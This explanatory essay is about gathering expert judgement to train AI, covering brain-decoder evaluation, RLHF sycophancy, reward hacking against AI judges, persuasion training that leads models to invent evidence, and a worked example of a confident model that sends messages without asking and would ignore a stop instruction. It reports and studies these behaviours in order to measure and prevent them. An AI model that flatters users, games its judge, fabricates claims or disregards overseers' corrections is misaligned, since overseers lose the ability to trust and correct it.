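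The group may have failed because they had too little data or lost too much information in processing it. They reduced each brain image to 1,024 numbers and tried several ways of choosing or averaging the few images taken during each story. Moussa and Toneva's speech models improved as the hours of recording increased, so a larger moral data set might work.

The other explanation is that the recordings contained no usable information about moral judgement beyond what a model could get from reading the stories. fMRI may be too coarse to distinguish thinking an act cruel from thinking it careless. Or the recordings may reflect how vivid or upsetting a story is, which a model can already infer from the text.

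A developer could start to separate these explanations by training on increasing amounts of data and measuring each time how well the model predicts new brain recordings and how well it answers moral questions. If the predictions improved steadily but the moral answers didn't, a shortage of data would be a poor explanation. If neither improved, the developer could check whether the recordings predict who condemned the act in a story and who excused it, as in the test with images that divide people.

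## Testing how much a brain decoder really reads

Longer recordings help only if they contain something about the judgement a developer wants. In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, Evan Hubinger asked how much meaningful data, excluding noise, a person produces in 30 minutes with a brain-recording device compared with typing alone. Hubinger suggested a rough estimate, which is fairly easy to make for a decoder that outputs only yes or no.

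### Half an hour, measured in bits

One bit is the information in a fully reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Suppose the tutor wears a 128-channel EEG cap that takes 500 samples a second from each channel and stores each sample as a 16-bit number. In 30 minutes it records 128 × 500 × 16 × 1,800 bits, or about 1.8 billion. The cap would record just as many bits on a mannequin, so this total doesn't measure how much meaningful data it collects.

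A better measure is how much the decoder's output narrows down what she thought. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, give the standard formula. With two equally likely answers and a decoder that is right with probability p, it becomes:

bits per reading = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

A decoder choosing between two options gives 0 bits per reading if it is right half the time, like a coin toss, and 1 bit if it is always right. At 70 per cent accuracy it gives 0.119 bits per reading, so it takes more than eight readings to match one reliable answer.

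| Source | Calculation | Bits in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEG decoder, 70% accurate, read every 5 seconds | 360 × 0.119 | 43 |
| Button press, 95% accurate, every 5 seconds | 360 × 0.714 | 257 |
| Typing at 40 words a minute | 1,200 words × 6 characters × 1 bit | 7,200 |

The typing figure counts the space after each word and assumes one bit per character, because English is predictable enough that most letters add little information. The first two rows assume the tutor forms a new verdict every five seconds. If her opinion of a reply lasts 30 seconds, six consecutive readings reflect the same verdict and the totals are lower.

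On these assumptions, the decoder gives as much information in half an hour as the tutor could type in 11 seconds. Pressing a button would give six times as much as the decoder.

A developer can learn at most these 43 bits from plain yes-or-no verdicts, but other uses of brain data could yield more. Suppose the decoder also gives a confidence score, and is 90 per cent accurate on the half of its readings marked "confident" and 50 per cent accurate on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 70 per cent, but the total rises to 96 bits. The calculation doesn't apply to brain-tuning, because brain-tuning trains a model on tens of thousands of voxels without reducing them to a verdict.

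The number of bits also doesn't measure usefulness. The tutor could type 7,200 bits about the weather. The 43 bits might be useful if they captured a reaction that she couldn't put into words, but the developer would need to show that they did.

### Why the signal is hard to read

EEG electrodes on the scalp capture only about 5 per cent of the original brain activity because the skull and other tissues weaken the signal, according to Altaheri, Karray and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning*. The tissues also blur the signal, so each electrode picks up a mixture of activity from many places.

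With fMRI and fNIRS, the main problem is the slow response of blood flow, which better sensors can't speed up.

Blinking or clenching the jaw changes the voltage at the scalp, and software can remove only some of this change. Movement can also make a decoder look better at reading the brain than it is. If the tutor frowns at bad replies, an EEG decoder may succeed by detecting the muscles in her forehead, and a webcam could detect the frown more cheaply.

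Recordings also change from day to day and differ between people. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, measured this over eight days in two people who read sentences and then silently recalled them. Conditions were unusually good, because the researchers had picked these two from seven volunteers for their concentration after five days of meditation training, and had made each a personal head case to keep the electrodes in place. The table shows how similar pairs of recordings were, as an average correlation in per cent.

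| Recordings compared | Same sentence | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, close together in time | 21.7 | 21.5 |
| Same person, different days | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Different people | 14.3 | 14.8 |

Changing the sentence made little difference to the similarity, but waiting until another day lowered it by more than three points. A decoder therefore has to detect the sentence's small effect among the much larger effects of the day and the person. Signals from implants also drift. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) found in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* that their decoder's performance varied because the signal degraded between sessions.

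The usual way to reduce noise is to average repeated recordings of the same event. Averaging n recordings shrinks random noise by a factor of √n, so 25 recordings cut it to a fifth. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) describes combining several recordings as essential for usable speech decoding without surgery. This works for a word, which a person can hear 25 times, but not for the tutor's first reaction to a reply, which happens only once.

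### Teacher forcing

Some researchers try to turn EEG directly into text. Their decoders usually write one word at a time, using the earlier words to help choose the next. In teacher forcing, researchers replace the decoder's own earlier words with the correct ones. This is a sensible way to train a decoder, but in a test it reveals much of the answer, and nobody could supply the correct words in real use. Suppose the tutor is thinking "two fifths is less than a half". A decoder that has received "two fifths is less than a" can guess "half" without any EEG.

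In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues tested how much this mattered, using EEG recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They trained decoders on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each decoder on both. The table gives results for a decoder built on the language model BART. The score, BLEU-1, is roughly the percentage of the decoder's words that also appear in the correct sentence.

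| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing almost tripled the decoder's score, and EEG added nothing to it. With teacher forcing, the decoder produced exactly the same garbled near-match to one lukewarm film review from EEG as from noise. Without it, the decoder's output from the EEG for that review was a sentence about someone being elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946.

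The noise control is what exposed the problem. A score of 39 looks respectable until random numbers get it too.

### Is decoding without teacher forcing feasible?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues argue that it is, and that earlier data sets failed because they didn't allow for EEG's instability. For their benchmark, COFETT, which came out in July 2026, two volunteers silently recalled each sentence either 4 or 16 times on a fixed schedule. The decoder turns EEG into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning. The benchmark scores how closely this embedding correlates with the correct sentence's embedding, and doesn't score written text.

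Eight decoders scored between 9 and 17 per cent with EEG and between 1 and 7 per cent with noise. When the researchers replaced the repetitions with new sentences, keeping the total recording time the same, the EEG scores fell almost to the level of the noise scores.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the training and test recordings contained the same sentences, even though they came from different sessions. A decoder could therefore do well by matching each recording to a sentence from training, without being able to read a new one. Adding training sentences from outside the test set didn't improve the scores, which fits this explanation.

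The noise control also has a problem. For all eight decoders, the noise score on COFETT, which is in Chinese, matches the one on an older English data set to two decimal places. The researchers may have reused the old scores. If so, the noise decoders could not have learned COFETT's repeated sentences, and some of the gap between the EEG and noise scores could come from those repeated sentences rather than the EEG.

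The written output was still poor. The decoder with the highest embedding score got a BLEU-1 of 16.2 with EEG and 16.0 with noise. Zhang, Bao and colleagues estimate that a person would have to repeat each sentence about 700 times for EEG to match its meaning as closely as a translation does. COFETT may show that EEG contains a trace of which rehearsed sentence someone is recalling, but asking an expert to repeat each thought 700 times is not practical.

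### Other ways the answer leaks

The answer can also leak through the way researchers cut up a recording, so banning teacher forcing isn't enough. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used EEG and MEG recordings from 723 people who were reading or listening. For each word, the decoder received three seconds of the recording, starting when the word began. It decoded all the words in a sentence together.

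Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring pieces overlap. A decoder can line up the shared part to work out how long each word lasted, which narrows down what the word was, since "the" takes less time to say than "afternoon".

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, tested whether decoders exploit the timing of words. They used MEG recordings from one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech, and tested the 50 most common words, so guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time. The decoder identified 22.3 per cent of the words from MEG, 22.0 per cent from an artificial signal cut at the same points, and 22.9 per cent from the timing alone. When it had to decode each word separately from MEG, it identified only 9.5 per cent.

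The lower figure was more useful. Jayalath and Parker Jones built a simpler decoder that handles each word separately, averaged its output over five recordings of each word, and combined the result with a language model. They tested it on 100 short sentences a patient might need, such as requests for water, with a vocabulary of 92 words. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text.

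| Information used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| MEG alone | 74.3% |
| Language model and MEG | 36.6% |
| Language model and noise | 97.1% |
| Language model and MEG output from the wrong words | 88.3% |

Neither source was much use alone, but together they halved the errors. The last row gives a stricter control that the film-review study lacked, using real brain recordings instead of noise. With a single recording of each word, the error rate was 65.6 per cent.

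A decoder can also get the right answer from the length of a recording. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced MEG with random noise but kept the length of each recording, and a decoder still picked the right next token 66.3 per cent of the time. The advantage almost vanished when they made every recording the same length and tested only on speech that had not appeared in training. Under those stricter rules, a decoder using real MEG still picked the matching three-second sound clip from 1,464 candidates 44 per cent of the time, which shows that MEG does contain information about what a person hears. A decoder using EEG did little better than chance.

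### The best results for speech and text

| Recording | What people were doing | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | Trying to speak | 125,000 words | 2.5% |
| MEG | Typing | Natural sentences | 39% |
| MEG | Listening, five recordings per word | 92 words | 36.6% |
| fMRI | Listening to stories | 6,867 words | About 93% |

The implant result comes from a participant with ALS. The review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that the error rate with the large vocabulary began at 9.8 per cent and later averaged 2.5 per cent for set sentences and 3.7 per cent in conversation. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed as 31.6 words a minute. Language models help a lot here too. Khanday and colleagues' decoder, which worked without one, had a character error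 rate of 23.8 per cent.

The typing result comes from Meta. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for 10 hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The best participant's error rate was about 22 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026), and accuracy was still improving as the researchers added data. But the system learns from people moving their fingers, and *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026) says it is unclear how patients who can't do this could use it.

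The listening result isn't directly comparable, despite its similar error rate. Jayalath and Parker Jones told the decoder when each word began and how many words the sentence had, and assembled the test sentences from words recorded separately. The best earlier error rate without surgery was 88 per cent for ordinary sentences of continuous speech.

The fMRI figure is harsh for a different reason. That system tried to reconstruct the meaning of a story, and a good paraphrase can be scored wrong on nearly every word. Yang and colleagues warn that picking from a list, paraphrasing and transcribing need different tests, even though all three produce text.

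Jayalath and colleagues compared such systems by calculating how many bits each conveys per word. A word of everyday English carries 9.77 bits if one knows only how common each word is. The best implant conveys 9.16 of these bits, the fMRI system 0.36, and MEG 0.24. The MEG figure is probably too high because it comes from the decoder that exploits word timing.

At 31.6 words a minute, the implant would convey about 8,700 bits in half an hour. Typing at 40 words a minute would convey about 11,700 on the same scale. That figure is higher than the 7,200 calculated earlier because this scale ignores how much the rest of the sentence helps to predict each word. So, to answer Hubinger's question, brain recording with an implant can come fairly close to typing.

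The decoder conveys only the words that the person is trying to say. That could transform the life of someone who can't speak, but the tutor can type hers for a developer. None of these systems reads an opinion that she hasn't put into words.

Brain decoders also depend on the cooperation of the person being recorded. The typists and the MEG listener sat through many hours of recording, and the implant user had to try to say each word. In the COFETT experiment, volunteers had to recite the sentence they had just recalled at ten random points in each session. If they got two or more badly wrong, they had to rest and start the session again. A tutor who was bored, or who didn't want a machine to read her reactions, could probably spoil the data by thinking about something else.

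### A test for a judgement decoder

Suppose a company offers the developer an EEG decoder that is supposed to detect whether the tutor approves of a reply. A fair test would go like this:

1. **Record her own verdicts.** The tutor reads each reply, and only then does the screen show which button means "good". The positions vary at random, so the decoder can't use her preparation to move a particular finger. She judges some of the replies again another day, which shows how consistent the labels are.
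2. **Keep the test separate.** The test uses new replies and recordings from days that the decoder hasn't trained on. If the company says that the decoder works for anyone, the test also needs new people, with no calibration. All the recordings have the same length.
3. **Measure what the text gives away.** The developer trains a good model to predict her verdicts from the replies alone. The EEG has to improve on that model, not on a coin toss.
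4. **Replace the EEG.** The developer trains and tests the decoder again with random noise, and then with the tutor's EEG from other replies. If it does as well with either, the original result didn't depend on her reaction to the reply in front of her.

Few of the approval experiments described earlier would pass all four steps. The fNIRS decoder failed with new people, the film-review decoder learned from labels that described the sentences, and the brain-guided reasoning study used random data but not recordings from other problems.

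The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the text model gets 288 of 400 new replies right and the EEG decoder gets 296, two percentage points more. The replies that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. If they differ on 60 replies, the EEG decoder must be right on 34 of those and the text model on 26. When two models are equally good, the typical gap from chance alone is about √60, or 7.7, so a gap of 8 is very weak evidence that the EEG decoder is better.

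With 4,000 replies and the same percentages, the gap would be 80, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 24. That would be good evidence that the EEG helps. But the tutor would by then have rated 4,000 replies by hand, and the developer could train a reward model directly on those ratings. The decoder would be worth the trouble only if it then labeled many more replies, or worked for tutors who hadn't rated any.

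## How captured judgement can make a model unsafe

Training on the output of the company's decoder could produce a worse model even if the decoder passes every step of that test and correctly detects the tutor's approval, because she may approve of something in the moment that she wouldn't choose after some thought. Ratings and comparisons carry the same risk, and detailed data about people and their skills creates other risks.

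### Reactions that people wouldn't stand by

The tutor reads a reply that makes fun of the child's two fifths. It surprises her, she looks at it longer than at any other reply, and she laughs. A decoder could report all of this correctly, but she would say no if asked whether to send the reply to a nine-year-old. The developer wants to know what she would endorse after thinking about its effect on the child, and her attention, surprise and amusement don't reveal that.

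Deliberate ratings can go wrong in the same way. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It agreed with users and flattered them too readily, and it also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

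Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so the testers' impression was its only evidence against the good results, and it went ahead with the launch. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days after the release began.

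The testers' unease was the kind of tacit knowledge that developers say they want. OpenAI had turned users' quick reactions into a reward and overruled the people who had spent longest learning how the model should behave. It has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

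Later research suggests that the problem was not limited to one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

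In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were afterwards about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and rated its answers more highly (by about 9 per cent, according to the 2025 preprint). A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward the behaviour that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

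### Asking again after the outcome

One way to get a more considered judgement is to wait until people know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, using a larger language model to simulate the customers. For one version, the simulated customer judged each conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, the customer first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the resolution it needed.

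The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who had to ask about features they couldn't see. After deciding whether to buy, each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
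| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the initial ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The first chatbot had learned to claim that products met the customer's needs when they didn't, which pleased people until they found out the claims were false.

Simulated outcomes remove much of the incentive to do this, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised. If the television lacks the right resolution, saying otherwise won't improve the outcome the customer sees before judging. This works even if the simulation contains mistakes, as long as the chatbot can't influence them.

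Shopping is an easy case because the customer has a clear requirement and soon finds out whether the product meets it. The tutor could rate a reply again after seeing what the child wrote next, but would have to wait months to find out whether the child still remembered how to add fractions. Simulating that outcome would require a good model of how children learn, which the developer may not have.

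Before release, a developer can measure the gap between people's first and later ratings, and can test for sycophancy. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. Sycophancy also fell in early tests with real users, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones.

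Efforts to reduce flattery can also go too far. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than the previous version but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging or moralising. Developers need to measure both problems.

### Why a shared blind spot is worse than noise

Training can also exploit mistakes that raters make consistently. Collecting more ratings cancels out random errors but not shared ones, as with the five raters who all favoured length. If raters prefer any answer that cites a study and never check the references, more ratings will only make the developer more confident in answers based on invented studies.

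Training then makes the favoured kind of answer more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this happens when raters prefer replies that agree with a user's mistake. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model that has learned from people's choices.) In the simplest case, where every agreeing reply gets one score and every correction gets another, their result reduces to:

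new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(pressure × score advantage)

Pressure is how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the starting model. Suppose the model originally agrees with a mistake 10 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 9), and the raters' bias gives agreement a 1-point advantage.

| Pressure | Replies that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 45% |
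| 4 | 86% |

A small bias in the ratings can therefore become a large one in the model. If the model had never agreed with mistakes, training would have had nothing to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues also show that checking average scores isn't enough. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 19 out of 20 agreeing replies score 0 and the other is charming enough to score 4. Agreeing replies average only 0.2, and light training, at a pressure of 0.5, reduces their share of all replies from 10 to 8 per cent. But at a pressure of 2 their share rises to 69 per cent, because stronger training increasingly favours the few highest-scoring replies. A developer who tested for sycophancy only early in training would wrongly conclude that training reduces it.

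To see how common the bias is, the researchers had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with each user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models, and the agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model generate several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and reduced it on the rest.

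The paper proposes subtracting a penalty when a reply agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the first example, the penalty would be 1 point. The penalty leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, but it requires a program that reliably recognises agreement, and a model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes as well. The paper derives the penalty mathematically but doesn't test it in training.

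It may also help to change who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias will be stronger when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, since people with a mistaken belief are likely to prefer answers that share it. A developer could test this by comparing how question writers and independent raters judge the same answers. Raters' moods and tiredness can also produce consistent errors, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for such errors.

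### Models that win approval without being right

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how RLHF affected a chatbot's honesty. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase. In a test about shopping, all four kinds of misleading language measured also increased, including unverified claims and paltering, which is using true statements to create a false impression. The increases were smaller on political questions, between about 4 and 10 per cent.

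It is easier to see when approval stops matching correctness in mathematics, because each answer is either right or wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to convince a weaker judge model, which never saw the right answers, that its solutions were correct. (RLAIF is the same kind of training with an AI judge in place of people, and reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward.) The trained model improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

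The researchers' remedy was a debate in which a second copy of the model criticised each solution, and the judge read both before deciding. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, its author earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic had a reason to point out errors the judge had missed.

Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the correct answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed high for much longer. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy peaks and then declines is risky even if the peak is good.

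The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments with no length limit, critics won on almost every question by writing longer and longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short critique may leave out something the judge needs. They haven't shown that debate would help human raters judge something like tutoring, where a critic could be persuasive about a matter of taste.

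A developer can look for the same pattern in most kinds of training by keeping some questions whose answers the raters don't know. If approval rises during training while accuracy on those questions stays flat or falls, the model is probably exploiting the raters, much as models trained on rubrics learn to collect easy points. For tutoring, the questions could include replies with subtle mathematical errors that a second tutor, given more time, has already found.

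### Predicting people and influencing them

A model that predicts what the tutor will approve of can also help someone influence her, and the better it captures her judgement, the more it helps. A company that wanted to sell her a textbook could write 1,000 versions of its message, use the model to predict her reaction to each, and send her only the version with the highest score.

Language models can already mislead people without any personal data. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports two studies in which persuaders tried to steer people towards particular answers. Despite their safety training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 argued for wrong answers when told to. They reduced people's accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points, and did better than human persuaders who had a financial incentive.

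Rewarding a model for changing minds can make it less honest even if nobody asks it to lie. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court. A second model played the juror and reported the probability that it would convict. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor mainly for raising that probability over three rounds of argument. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so they could tell when the prosecutor had made something up.

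When the juror's initial belief was only 10 per cent, one prosecutor's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points after training. The prosecutors invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. They also put more pressure on the juror to change its belief. Invented evidence and logical argument were both among the tactics most strongly associated with success. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could favour whichever was easier to learn.

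Some of these inventions weren't deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether their own invented claims were in the evidence, the models often accepted the claims as true, and they got worse at recognising inventions as training went on. Training the models to detect inventions didn't reliably make them more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for unacceptable ones worked best, and a few honest demonstrations also helped.

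The juror was an AI model, so these figures don't show how people would respond. We also don't know how much personal data would add to a model's influence. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews and survey data together predicted choices about real money no better than demographic details did. A developer can test this before release by randomly giving the model either a person's real profile or a stranger's, then measuring how far the model shifts that person's beliefs and how often it shifts them towards something false.

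### When a model is too sure to ask

Detailed data about a person might also weaken that person's control over a model. The concern applies to models designed to act on an uncertain estimate of what a person wants. The uncertainty gives such a model a reason to accept correction, because the person's objection is evidence of what they want. In a comment on *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, one reader warned that one such design, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, stops being corrigible (open to correction) "if it can accurately predict you".

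Suppose a model has drafted a message to a child's parents. Sending it is worth 10 points if the tutor would approve and −10 if she wouldn't. The model can send the message straight away or ask her first, which costs half a point of her time. If she would approve with probability p, and she always blocks a bad message when asked, the average values are:

send without asking = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

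ask first = 10p − 0.5

At a probability of 70 per cent, sending is worth 4 points and asking is worth 6.5, so the model asks. At 99 per cent, sending is worth 9.8 and asking 9.4, so it sends without asking. It switches from asking to sending at 95 per cent. By the same calculation, if the tutor tells the model to stop and it is certain that she is making a mistake by her own standards, it has no reason to obey.

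This matters more because the model's confidence is not always justified. If all its data came from tutors who liked gentle messages, it might estimate 99 per cent when the true figure for this tutor was 70. It would then send every such message, average 4 points instead of 6.5, and never ask the question that could have revealed the mistake.

The best reply is that developers can design models to stay uncertain about what a person wants. Predicting what she does is different from knowing what she wants. For example, the recordings of the tutor asking questions were consistent both with her wanting to make the child think and with her wanting to fill time. A model that treated both explanations as possible could predict her next question perfectly and still have a reason to ask her about an unfamiliar case. It could also treat any objection from her as strong evidence that its estimate of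 what she wanted was wrong.

This works only if the true explanation is among those the model considers. If it isn't, more data may make the model confident in a false one. Capping the model's confidence can also fail. A cap of 90 per cent would make it ask in the example above, but if the penalty for asking were 2 points instead of half a point, it would stop asking once its confidence reached 80 per cent. For important decisions, it is probably safer to make the model obey an instruction to stop, regardless of its estimate.

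A developer can test this by having the tutor overrule the model when it is very confident about what she wants, including some cases where it is wrong. The developer can then give the model more of her personal data and repeat the test. If the model predicts her wishes better but complies less often, the extra data have made it harder to correct.

### Hands-on skills that are dangerous to spread

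Some expertise would be dangerous in a model even if the model learned it perfectly. Biological weapons are the usual example. People have long thought that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the barriers to making them, because written instructions leave out much of what a practitioner knows. Someone working alone may not be able to tell whether an experiment failed because of bad luck or a mistake, which they would normally learn from more experienced colleagues. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s but failed to cause mass casualties with them, though lack of skill was probably not the only reason.

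An AI model could lower this barrier by advising a novice as an experienced colleague would. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) measured part of this ability with questions about practical laboratory problems that are hard to answer from published sources. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent.

A model can answer questions about a task without enabling someone to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either internet access alone or internet access and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those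 differences could have been due to chance. The trial suggests that much of the barrier to novices doing laboratory work remained in mid-2025, though models have improved a great deal since then.

Developers have responded cautiously. When OpenAI released GPT-5's reasoning model in August 2025, it applied its safeguards for high biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model could help people who had basic training but could not replace rare expert talent.

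Collecting tacit knowledge could shrink that remaining gap. A company might film skilled laboratory workers to train a harmless research assistant, and the recordings could contain the details that papers leave out. The clearest protection is to decide before filming, with advice from biosecurity specialists, which skills not to record. For material that is useful in medicine but also hazardous, a developer could train a separate model and restrict who can use it.

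Before release, the developer can compare a model trained on the recordings with one trained without them, using practical questions that neither has seen. Trials with people are slower but measure the risk more directly, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes such trials. Trials should test the model with and without its safeguards, because a user may find a way around them. The tasks should be harmless substitutes that require similar skills, and the developer should keep the detailed results confidential, since a list of the steps where novices fail would help someone trying to cause harm.

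## Consent, pay and confidentiality when experts train AI

Most expertise is safe to share, but experts still need to know what they are agreeing to. They rarely deal with the AI developer directly. Intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake recruit and pay the experts, then sell their work to developers. A tutor could write model answers and rubrics for months without learning which developer's AI she is training.

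### How companies buy expert work

Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. Its revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion a year, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Mercor, which three 19-year-olds started in 2023, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week (Josh Dzieza, *You Could Be Next*, 2026). Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for the investigation, which he wrote for The Verge and New York Magazine.

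One of them, Katya (not her real name), had lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. An AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her about her CV over a webcam. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a project if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. When that project ended within days, Mercor offered another, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed, which left little time to get advice on the contract.

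Advertised pay for experts who train AI varies widely. At the high end, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that companies advertise to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

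Advertised rates also exclude unpaid time. If the tutor earns $60 an hour for ten hours but spends another five reading instructions and waiting for tasks, she earns $40 an hour. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said projects came to demand more work in less time for less money. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first but harder, and it paid $8 an hour less. Unhappy workers may have been more willing to talk, so we can't tell from the interviews how common this is across the industry.

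### Monitoring and its effect on the data

Mercor's contractors have to run time-tracking software while they work. A company spokeswoman said the software confirms that people are working during the hours they bill and aren't using AI to do the job, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted as The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026). Contractors' use of AI matters to developers because they are paying for human judgement, and some contractors have sent them chatbot output instead.

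The monitoring can also make the data worse. One writer in Dzieza's investigation was monitored by a program called Insightful, which timed him to the second and showed a message if he didn't type for several minutes. The company could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. He started switching it off while he read the instructions so that he would seem faster, which meant he wasn't paid for that time. A tutor who stops typing to think about a child is doing what the developer wants, but this kind of software would probably record her as idle.

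A retail expert had to write requests that would make an AI model fail. Her time limit fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She switched Insightful off, asked Copilot and ChatGPT to help her write the requests, and used another chatbot to make them sound human. A developer who bought her work as expert judgement would have received a mixture of her judgement and the chatbots' output.

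### What a contributor would need to know

Mercor's managers called the customer only "the client", and Katya never learned what her first project was for. Workers who discover the client's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them say only that they are providing expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Developers presumably want secrecy because competitors could use a list of projects to work out what a developer's models do badly. But the secrecy leaves workers without much of the information they need to decide whether to take part.

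| What the tutor needs to know | Why it could change her decision |
|---|---|
| What the developer will use her work for | She may be happy to help test a tutoring model but not to help build one |
| Who the client is | She may object to the company, or already work for its competitor |
| Who else can use her work | A fair price for one project may be a poor price if five developers get the same recordings |
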